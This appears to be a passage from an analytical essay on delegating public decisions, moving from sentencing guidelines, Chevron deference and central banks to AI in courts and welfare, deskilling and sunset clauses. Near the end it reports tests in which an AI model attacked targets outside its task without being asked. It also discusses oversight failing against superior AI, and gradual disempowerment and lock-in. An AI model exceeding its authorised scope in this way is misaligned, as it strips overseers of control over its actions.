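Crack cocaine became the most notorious example. A 1986 law set the same five-year minimum for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the Commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into the guidelines. The Commission later concluded that the penalties for crack were out of proportion to the harm and asked Congress to change them. This known bias in the formula would have been easy to correct if Congress had wanted to, but Congress did not reduce the ratio to 18 to 1 until 2010.

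The binding system ended over a different objection, that judges were raising sentences based on facts no jury had found. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack, after hearing evidence of 92.5 grams. On those facts, the guidelines allowed at most 262 months. At sentencing, the judge decided that Booker had probably possessed another 566 grams, which the jury had heard nothing about. That raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge gave him 30 years.

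In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they let facts that the jury had not found increase the maximum sentence. The Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding instead of keeping it and having juries find the extra facts. It reasoned that Congress would have preferred advisory guidelines to such a complicated system. The sentencing grid stayed the same, but judges could now treat it as a recommendation.

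Judges still have to consult the guidelines. In 2024 they varied from them in about 33 per cent of 61,678 sentences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). As with Dane County's bail scores, some of the other two-thirds may reflect judges who would have chosen the same sentence anyway. But sentencing clearly did not go back to the way it was in 1983.

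### Did the grid make sentences more equal?

Where a courthouse assigns cases at random, each judge should get a similar mix, so large differences between judges' average sentences come mostly from the judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) used this method and found that the expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17 per cent (4.9 months) just before the federal sentencing guidelines to 11 per cent (3.9 months) in the years after. In a 2014 study, Crystal Yang found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory.

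These results suggest that binding rules made judges somewhat more consistent and that the improvement faded once the rules stopped binding. But more than ten years after the reform, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found no consensus among researchers that the guidelines had reduced unwarranted disparity at all. Comparing judges also misses unequal treatment before sentencing. If one prosecutor charges a robber for having a gun and another prosecutor ignores a similar robber's gun, the two robbers will get different sentences even from judges who follow the guidelines perfectly.

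The evidence on race is also disputed. In 2017 the Commission reported that Black men received sentences about 19 per cent longer than those of similar white men. Some people used its work to argue for making the guidelines binding again. A Federal Defenders fact sheet from January 2018 called the analysis flawed and warned that a mandatory system would increase racial injustice. The crack ratio shows why that is possible. Comparing defendants with the same guideline range can reveal a judge who treats them differently, but not a guideline that gives one group longer ranges.

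Making the guidelines advisory did not undo their other effects either. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy*, an essay written twenty years after the ruling, reports that the average federal sentence has since risen and that the system has become more complex.

### Forty years of deference to agencies

American courts also gave up some of their power to interpret the law, and later took it back. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the parties disputed what counted as a "source" of air pollution. If each boiler in a factory was a separate source, a company needed a permit to install a new one that polluted heavily. If the whole factory was one source, the company could avoid the permit by cutting pollution elsewhere on the site. The Reagan administration's environmental agency chose the second reading, and the Supreme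 Court let it stand.

The ruling led to a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the exact question. If Congress had not, the court accepted any reasonable answer from the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another. The justices reasoned that agencies know more than judges about technical subjects and, unlike judges, answer to an elected president.

The Chevron test seems to have helped agencies considerably. Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) found that federal appeal courts sided with the agency 77 per cent of the time when they applied the test, compared with 39 per cent when they decided the question afresh. The gap probably overstates the test's effect, because courts may have been more willing to apply it where they already thought the agency was right.

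Deference shrank gradually before it ended. The Supreme Court limited it to certain kinds of agency decision in 2001 and refused to apply it to some questions of great economic and political importance. After 2016 it stopped using the test to uphold agency decisions. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on herring boats. The Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must use independent judgement about what a law means.

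The politics of deference changed over forty years, though the arguments for it did not change much and agencies did not obviously become worse at their work. Many conservatives welcomed *Chevron* when it protected Reagan's officials from liberal judges, and many later came to see agencies as the greater danger. *Loper Bright* still left agencies with a good deal of power, because judges may learn from their expertise and Congress can explicitly give them discretion.

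### Why central banks kept their independence

Central banks have kept their delegated power for longer than many politicians have liked. The Bank of England has set interest rates since the British government gave it that power in 1997. The government still chooses the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and a nine-member committee at the Bank decides how to meet it. This closely resembles the division between goals and means that Sætra proposed for AI.

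The economic argument for independence is that elected governments can't make a believable promise to keep inflation low. Lower interest rates can create jobs for a while, but only if inflation turns out higher than people expected. In a model by Barro and Gordon (1983), the government tries to minimise a cost:

cost = ½*π*² − *b*(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

Here *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *b* is how much the government gains from each point of surprise inflation. Whatever people expect, the government does best by choosing *π* = *b*, so if *b* is 4, it chooses 4 per cent. But people learn to expect 4 per cent and set wages and prices accordingly, so the inflation surprises no one and creates no extra jobs. The cost to the country is 8, when it would have been zero if everyone had expected no inflation and got none. A central bank that cares only about inflation avoids this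 outcome because it has no reason to create surprise inflation.

Alesina and Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation and no worse growth. This is a correlation, and Adam Posen has argued that strong opposition to inflation in a country may produce both an independent bank and stable prices.

Central bank independence has probably lasted because it suits the politicians who granted it, who can blame the bank when mortgage payments rise. Lenders may also quickly punish a government that interferes. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 and pushed for lower interest rates. Official inflation there passed 85 per cent in October 2022, although energy prices and other shocks also contributed. A published target helps too, because anyone can compare it with actual inflation. British inflation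 reached 11.1 per cent that month, more than five times the target, and the Bank of England still kept its powers.

The Bank's role has also grown. After the 2008 financial crisis it bought government and company bonds, with the Treasury's permission, and eventually held £895 billion of them. These purchases supported the economy but raised asset prices, which benefits people who already own assets. A technical job now had political consequences that nobody discussed much in 1997. Parliament can still take the power back by passing a law, and the Treasury can give the Bank orders in an emergency.

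### Chile's factory network

Governments were trying to use computers for management decades before LLMs. In 1971 officials in Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile asked Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help them run newly nationalised industries. The project, Cybersyn, connected factories to the capital by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. Eden Medina tells the project's history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

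Factories sent in figures on production and supplies, and a computer checked whether they had moved outside their normal range. If a cement works suddenly used much more fuel, the software would first warn its manager. The warning would go to the officials above him only if he failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. People still decided how to respond to the problems the computer picked out.

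Cybersyn's telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used it to learn where goods were short and which roads were open, and sent the remaining trucks where they were needed. The prediction software and control room never came into regular use. After the military coup of September 1973, the new regime abandoned the project. Cybersyn ended because its sponsors lost power, so its end is almost no evidence of whether it would have worked.

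### A nationality law written as a program

Ten years later, researchers at Imperial College London tried to turn a whole law into software. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes their work on a new and controversial law that defined several kinds of British citizenship. They chose it partly because court rulings had not yet complicated it.

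Under clause 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is British if either parent was then a British citizen or was settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the program's rule is:

*x* becomes British on date *y* if

- *x* was born in the UK on *y*,
- *y* is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- on *y*, a parent of *x* was British or was settled in the UK.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter, born in London in May 1983, is British, it prompts the user for his place and date of birth and his father's name. It then determines whether his father was British, using another part of the Act. It can display the reason for each question and the rules behind its answer.

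Other provisions were much harder to code.

| What the Act contains | What the program did | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement of "good character" | Assumed that the person met it and added "if he is of good character" to the answer | Judging his character |
| A minister's power to relax a time limit in special circumstances | Added a second rule that applied only if the minister agreed | Deciding whether to agree |
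| People who would have become citizens if they had not died | Used separate rules for the dead | Working out what the drafters had meant |
| Abandoned newborns, whom the Act presumes to be British | Treated them as British unless someone showed otherwise | Finding out about the parents |

Coding the last of these provisions exposed a gap in the law. If the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the child would seem to lose citizenship, but the Act did not provide for that. Sergot and colleagues therefore thought software could help drafters test a law before it took effect.

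A student translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without a lawyer's help. By the end of 1983, about 150 of some 500 rules were running on a small computer. The researchers never meant the program to decide real applications, and they tested it on only a few cases.

In 1986 this program couldn't judge an applicant's character, so nobody needed a law to stop it from doing so. An LLM can read an applicant's references and criminal record and write a confident-sounding paragraph about whether his character is good. If Parliament wants a person to make that judgement, it can no longer rely on software being unable to make it.

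### What made these roles grow and shrink

These roles grew mainly because people distrusted whoever held the power. Congress distrusted judges, judges doubted their own knowledge of air pollution, and economists distrusted politicians facing an election. Backlogs and cost mattered less in these cases than they do in today's courts and benefit offices. This suggests that a scandal involving human officials could expand AI's role faster than a better model would. Albania's government, for example, presented Diella as a cure for corruption.

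Roles rarely ended because of poor performance. *Booker* rested on the right to a jury and *Loper Bright* on the proper job of a court. Neither ruling depended on a count of mistakes, nor did the Dutch ruling that stopped SyRI. Robodebt comes closer to a case where failure led to withdrawal, but it ran for years after tribunals had begun to reject its method. A role can also shrink without anyone cancelling it, as when Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old bail habits.

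These examples show that delegation can shrink, but they may make reversals look more common than they are, because people tend to write histories of the delegations that cause disputes. Sweden has used software for routine tax decisions for decades, and few people outside the country have noticed. Some reversals were also partial. American judges still begin with the sentencing grid, and agencies still write thousands of pages of rules.

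The comparison with AI has serious limits. A sentencing grid could improve only if the Commission rewrote it, and its supporters had much the same case for it in 2004 as in 1987. Supporters of an AI system can make a new case with each new model, so a court or parliament that refuses to delegate a decision may face the same request a year later, with better evidence. A grid also had no effect until a judge used it, whereas an AI agent could carry out its own decisions, for example by stopping a payment.

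Agencies and central banks can act and learn, but they are made up of people. A committee can question an official, and a minister can replace her. Unlike software, she can also handle only a limited number of cases in a day.

Taking power back was also fairly easy in the American cases because the judges who regained it had stayed in practice. Federal judges kept sentencing people under the binding guidelines, and courts kept interpreting statutes throughout the *Chevron* years. If software wrote a court's rulings for twenty years, few of the court's judges might still know how to decide cases when they regained the legal power to do so.

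## When to hand over decisions, and when to take them back

Governments usually delegate a decision because someone else knows more about it, but the decision-maker they choose may have different aims. In a simple model of this trade-off used by economists and political scientists, a principal with the power to decide can either choose with limited knowledge or delegate to an agent who knows more but is biased.

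Suppose a council sets the weekly hours of home care for disabled residents. Call a resident's true need *θ*. The council knows only that need averages 20 hours, with a standard deviation, *σ*, of 6. If its loss is the square of the error, its best flat award is 20 hours, and the average loss is the variance of what it doesn't know:

average of (20 − *θ*)² = *σ*² = 36

An AI system that reads each file learns *θ* exactly but awards *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The loss is then *b*² for every resident, so the council should delegate if

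*b*² < *σ*²

The flat award causes a loss of 36. A system that awards four hours too few does better, with a loss of 16, but one that awards seven hours too few does worse, with a loss of 49. Real systems also misread files. Misreadings with a standard deviation of five hours, for example, add 25 to a system's loss. That would raise the loss from the system with the four-hour bias to 41, which is worse than the flat award.

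The alternative to AI is rarely a flat award, though. A caseworker who visits the resident might narrow her uncertainty to three hours, which cuts *σ*² to 9 and rules out delegating to any system with a bias of three hours or more. If AI explains the medical records to her, her uncertainty will fall further. Better AI therefore strengthens the case for using it as an adviser as well as for delegating to it. Under the model, delegation is better only where the caseworker can't easily make use of the AI's information herself.

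The main danger is an unknown bias, because the council can correct any bias it knows about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is unbiased and a 20 per cent chance that it awards 12 hours too few. The average squared bias is 0.2 × 12², or 28.8. This is below 36, so delegation is still the better choice under the model, despite a one-in-five chance of leaving every resident badly short of help.

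### Tests from administrative law

Legislatures have long had the same problem with expert agencies, whose work they can't fully check. American law deals with it through tests that a court can apply without knowing as much as the agency. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* suggests adapting several of these tests to AI. They might work for the council as follows.

1. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to award "appropriate" hours tells the system very little, while "enough hours to wash, eat and leave the house every day" gives a reviewer something to check awards against.
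2. Congress must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. The council would have to vote before the system could, for example, stop providing night care.
3. An agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, instead of plausible ones that it thinks of later.
4. A person should approve any unusually large change, such as a plan to move a tenth of all care hours from one district to another.

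The third test is the hardest for an LLM to pass, because its explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. The paper expresses hope that researchers will learn to inspect a model's workings well enough to give a fuller guarantee than is possible for a human official. If they succeed, AI agencies could be more capable and easier to control than human ones. But the paper calls its analysis preliminary and offers no formula for weighing knowledge against bias.

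### Ten periods with a system that may be faulty

These tests make a bad delegation less likely, but the council also has to plan for making one anyway. Consider a system that could run for ten periods, such as years. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is sound, in which case it gains 10 a period compared with human decisions. Otherwise it loses 60 a period. If the council can never withdraw it, its expected value is

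10 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60) = −40

If the council sees a failure and ends it after one period, a sound system still gains 100 in total, but a faulty one loses only 60:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = +68

The same system is a bad choice in the first case and a good one in the second. If a faulty system runs for *n* periods, the expected value is 80 − 12*n*, which is negative when *n* is greater than 6⅔.

A legal right to cancel does not reduce *n* by itself. If nobody can detect the fault, the system runs for all ten periods and the value is −40 again. Between these extremes, the value depends on how likely officials are to notice the fault in any one period.

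| Chance of noticing the fault each period | Average periods a faulty system runs | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | +68 |
| 50% | 2.0 | +56 |
| 20% | 4.5 | +26 |
| 10% | 6.5 | +2 |
| 0% | 10.0 | −40 |

A trial can do slightly better than quick withdrawal. Suppose the council doesn't act on the system's awards in the first period but compares them with its caseworkers', and this comparison reveals any fault. The council gives up one period's gain but avoids the loss, so the value is 0.8 × 90, or +72. The trial also spares residents a period of wrong awards. But it would miss a fault that appears only after an update or only in rare cases.

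*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that oversight would break down if an AI system's cognitive abilities far exceeded those of its overseers. It contrasts this with central banks, where the checks include public inflation figures, legislators' questions and the power to replace a governor. These all depend on someone who can judge the governor's performance independently. If nobody could judge an AI system's performance that way, all the checks on it would fail together.

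This argument is strongest where only an expert can recognise a good result. It is weaker for interest rates, because people who couldn't set them can still read the inflation figures. The council could likewise count how many residents go to hospital after a fall at home, however sophisticated the system that sets their hours. Sentencing has no such public measure, so a very capable system could be wrong there for years without the public noticing.

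Noticing a fault is also not enough if nobody is ready to take over. Suppose the council sees the fault in the first period but needs six more to hire and train caseworkers. The faulty system runs for seven periods, and the expected value falls from +68 to −4.

### Deskilling

Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, told a conference in November 2026 that courts could lose the skills they need to supervise AI, because judges' critical faculties will atrophy if machines do their research, analysis and writing (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). Courts would then insist that a person check every AI-generated judgment while removing the training that teaches people how to do so.

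His argument rests on how lawyers learn. A junior reads fifty cases and develops a sense of which ones matter, or drafts a note and has someone more experienced critique it in detail. A law firm that gives this work to AI may be more productive this year but fail to develop its own experts for the next ten years. Legal Cheek reports that Sales sees the greater long-term danger in people losing "the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong". In the ten-period example, deskilling would lower the chance of noticing a fault and lengthen the time it takes to replace the system.

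*The generative paradox* (2026) helps to explain why an institution might not foresee a shortage of people able to supervise the AI, recover from its failures and teach their successors. A person and a machine can produce better work together while the person's own ability stays the same or declines. Delegating many tasks to save time can therefore lead to this shortage, even though a court that tracks only the speed and quality of its rulings would see steady improvement.

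Sales made his argument without measurements, and the best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a very different skill from weighing evidence.

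Some lost skills don't matter, since few judges now need to find a case in a printed index. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a court or agency can delegate work to AI without losing human capacity if maintaining that capacity is part of the system. It should record where people corrected the AI, and where they came to depend on it so heavily that they could not explain its work in ordinary terms. Sales would protect parts of legal training in which people must research, draft and reason without AI. He expects a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to receive much more intensive training to supervise AI.

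A small cadre might be good at noticing faults, but it could not take back a whole court's caseload. Sales suggested that AI could rule first in regulatory, planning or welfare matters, with a human court reviewing its decisions. He thought experiments might also be possible in low-value civil disputes, but he treated serious crime as very different. European human rights law already accepts first decisions by specialist officials if courts supervise them properly. But the plan could also remove the job in which future reviewers gain their experience, since judges who hear appeals have often learned by deciding cases at first instance.

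### Why a better system is harder to refuse

*The Non-Delegable Core*, by Engin and Hand, describes an "accountability-capability paradox", in which people become less able to oversee AI systems as those systems surpass them. Engin and colleagues add that the pressure to delegate grows as systems become more capable, and that deferring to a system amounts to delegating to it. They conclude that further technical improvement can't relieve this pressure, and that institutions have to be designed to resist it.

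As an AI system improves, a caseworker who disagrees with it is less likely to be right. Suppose she is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and makes her mistakes independently of the system's. If the system is right in 70 per cent, she is right in 79 per cent of the cases where they disagree. If it improves to 99 per cent, she is right in only 8 per cent of them. A sensible manager would then tell her to stop objecting, and nobody would catch the 1 per cent of cases the system gets wrong.

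The example given, Robodebt, is less convincing. The Australian government progressively removed human review of debt notices, but officials had good reason to doubt the crude method of income averaging, so its capability can't explain why the government trusted it. A wish to save money can create the same pressure to remove human review without any improvement in the technology.

A flood of claims can have the same effect. Employment tribunals in Britain used to receive about 20 requests a year for interim relief, an emergency order to reinstate a dismissed worker or keep paying her. Infobae's *La tragedia de los bienes comunes, edición IA* (2026) reports that they now receive about 20 a month in each of 12 regional offices. That would be nearly 2,900 a year. The number of people bringing claims of all kinds rose by 39 per cent in the year to March 2026, and the backlog of individual claims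 rose by 55 per cent to 64,000. A case filed now might not be heard until 2030.

The judges suspect that AI is increasing the number of claims, because it lets workers prepare them quickly and cheaply, but the government has also given workers more grounds to sue. Whatever the causes, people with good claims wait longer. According to *AI искове, AI съдия*, a Bulgarian report of Sales's speech, he spoke of a "tsunami" of claims and, like Lord Reed, wondered whether courts would have to use AI to deal with it. Courts could therefore need AI because litigants use it, even if no judge thinks it makes better decisions than people.

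*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that strict monitoring can make AI more expensive than a human for high-stakes tasks. If a ruling costs £2 to generate and £150 to check properly, a court saves nothing by using AI to replace a judge who costs £120 a case. But the cost of checking protects human decisions only as long as someone pays it, and a court short of money could drop the checks and keep the £2 rulings.

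### Citizens' leverage and permanent values

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of that work, a government could neglect its citizens with fewer consequences for itself. This could happen without anyone seizing power. Each ministry could replace staff with AI for sensible reasons, until strikes, resignations and refusals to carry out unlawful orders no longer restrained the government.

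Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote, so legal rights can give people leverage that doesn't depend on their labour. AI could also give citizens new leverage by helping them read budgets and challenge decisions. But pensioners' votes count because officials run elections honestly and courts enforce the results, and a government might hand those tasks to AI. The argument also assumes that AI replaces most human work, which goes far beyond a program that decides refunds for peeling paint. It is a good reason to be more careful about handing over policing, tax enforcement and elections than small claims.

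Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a still more distant danger in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. Human institutions drift from their original goals because their members die, forget and disagree, and successors reinterpret the founders' aims. An institution run by AGI could store a detailed statement of its goals and test every successor against it. It could also keep several copies and repair any that changed. If each of three copies independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance of losing two in the same year would be about 3 in a million.

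They argue that such an institution could technically pursue fixed values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they do not forecast that this will happen. The institution would need AI whose goals people could set reliably, and enough power to stop every rival from changing it. No government today has either. Some permanence may be welcome, such as a constitution that makes it hard to abolish free elections, though people have been wrong before about which of their values deserved to last.

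One reply comes from Kolt and colleagues, who want AI to follow the law partly because law has established ways of adapting old rules to new conditions. If a legislature changed a statute, an AI designed to obey the law would change its behaviour too. This works only if people, rather than that AI, write and interpret the law.

### Four paths

AI's role could follow at least four paths, and parts of the same government could follow different ones. Forecasts of AI progress vary too much to show which path will prevail. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic suggests that, if current trends hold, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's date for AI outperforming strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations was 2050, assuming this happens this century.

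Evidence on whether AI agents stay within their authorised scope is more worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release with some safeguards switched off. In 29 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web (September 2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor that did not reliably keep within its limits. These were mostly computer security tests, so little can be inferred from them about benefit claims, but they do not support the idea that more capable agents will automatically be more obedient.

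The official position of the English courts is that AI may permanently advise but never decide a case. Public distrust, legal rights to a human judge and further incidents with AI agents would all help to keep that limit in place. But the judiciary has updated its guidance on AI three times since December 2023, and the share of lawyers using AI for work rose from 11 per cent in July 2023 to 94 per cent, according to TLT. Judges could come to accept nearly every AI recommendation even if the ban on AI decisions formally remained.

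Stepwise expansion would let an AI system do more as evidence about it accumulates. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes measuring how much a system decides, how independently it works and who is accountable for it. Regulators would set thresholds on each scale and adjust them as they learned more. One example is an AI system that helps dispatch emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most decisions and everyone knows who is responsible. As the city expands the system, it acts more independently in real time and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers, changes that a fixed label such as "decision support" would not reflect.

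Engin and Hand compare their thresholds to credit scoring, where banks relax their lending standards in good times and tighten them in bad ones. But banks make many of their worst loans after several good years, and a government could make the same mistake by loosening its thresholds after a lucky run. It would be safer to decide in advance what evidence to require. To be 95 per cent confident that serious errors affect fewer than 1 decision in 1,000, an agency would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no serious errors. It would also have to repeat much of that work after a major update, because the new version may behave differently. Engin and Hand also warn against adjusting thresholds in response to every small fluctuation, which would leave everyone unsure of the rules.

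Governments are more likely to expand AI's role and then cut it back if a failure is visible, its victims can organise and people can still do the work, as American judges could when they regained discretion over sentencing. Governments can also cut back too far. Suppose that, in the ten-period example, a scandal elsewhere leads them to cancel half of all sound systems after one period, along with every faulty one. The expected value falls from +68 to +32. Governments with good records of each system's performance could keep the sound ones.

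AI can become entrenched in government without anyone voting for it. Engin and Hand note that credit-scoring tools introduced as "decision support" gained real authority as their human reviewers deferred to them. Dame Victoria Sharp has warned of the same gradual drift in the courts, The Justice Gap reports. Lost skills, dependence on a single supplier and laws written around one program would then make withdrawal more expensive each year. The Law Society sees a possibly temporary chance to influence how AI agents enter the English justice system.

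### Safeguards for withdrawal

A sunset clause ends a system's authority on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the ten-period example, suppose nobody would notice a fault without a review, but a review after five periods reliably finds it. The review then raises the expected value from −40 to +20. If the legislature renews without learning anything, the expected value stays at −40.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record. They force legislators to make a decision but don't ensure that it is a careful one. In 2001, for example, the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several renewals.

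A reauthorisation vote is more useful if members receive an independent report first and vote on each task separately. In a single vote, members could renew a doubtful tool that selects families for investigation because it is bundled with a popular one that fills in tax returns. Members also need a realistic alternative to renewal. If benefit payments would stop when a system's authority expired, members would renew it whatever the evidence showed. The law could instead limit an expired system to advisory use and set aside enough money for people to make the decisions.

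People can supply the evidence for such votes by deciding some of the same cases as the AI. Suppose a tribunal's AI decides 20,000 cases a year, and people also decide 400 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's answer. If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, the sample has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects 1 case in 1,000, the chance is only 33 per cent, so the tribunal would also have to select unusual cases deliberately. People would then have to examine the disagreements to find out which decision was wrong.

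The same sample would do much less to keep a workforce ready. At five hours a case, 400 cases take 2,000 hours, little more than one full-time judge's work for a year. Taking back all 20,000 cases would require about 60 judges. A tribunal that wants a fallback could rotate many judges through the sample, keep a reserve of recently retired judges, and switch the AI off in one region for a week each year to see how long the work takes without it. The yearly shutdown would be expensive and would delay some cases, but it would show whether the tribunal could actually stop using the AI.

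Governments could also borrow from proposals for AI companies, which are handing more of their own work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that these companies disclose which major decisions they reserve for people, whether the people who approve them form their own judgement, and how often agents exceed their authority. A ministry could publish the same information. If its officials approved 999 of 1,000 recommendations, spending only seconds on each, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the officials were using their own judgement.

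In the constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to widen what AI may do on its own as trust grows. It considers granting AI high-stakes power that people can't take back a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now where possible. This matches the lesson of the ten-period example, and it is notable because Anthropic would profit from wider use of AI.

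But the position binds no government, and Anthropic can revise it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the company is considering human approval for certain decisions as AI takes on more of its research, but has not specified which ones. A principle against granting irrevocable power is also easiest to apply when someone openly proposes such a grant. A benefits agency could grant AI that power without anyone proposing it, by letting its last experienced caseworkers retire.
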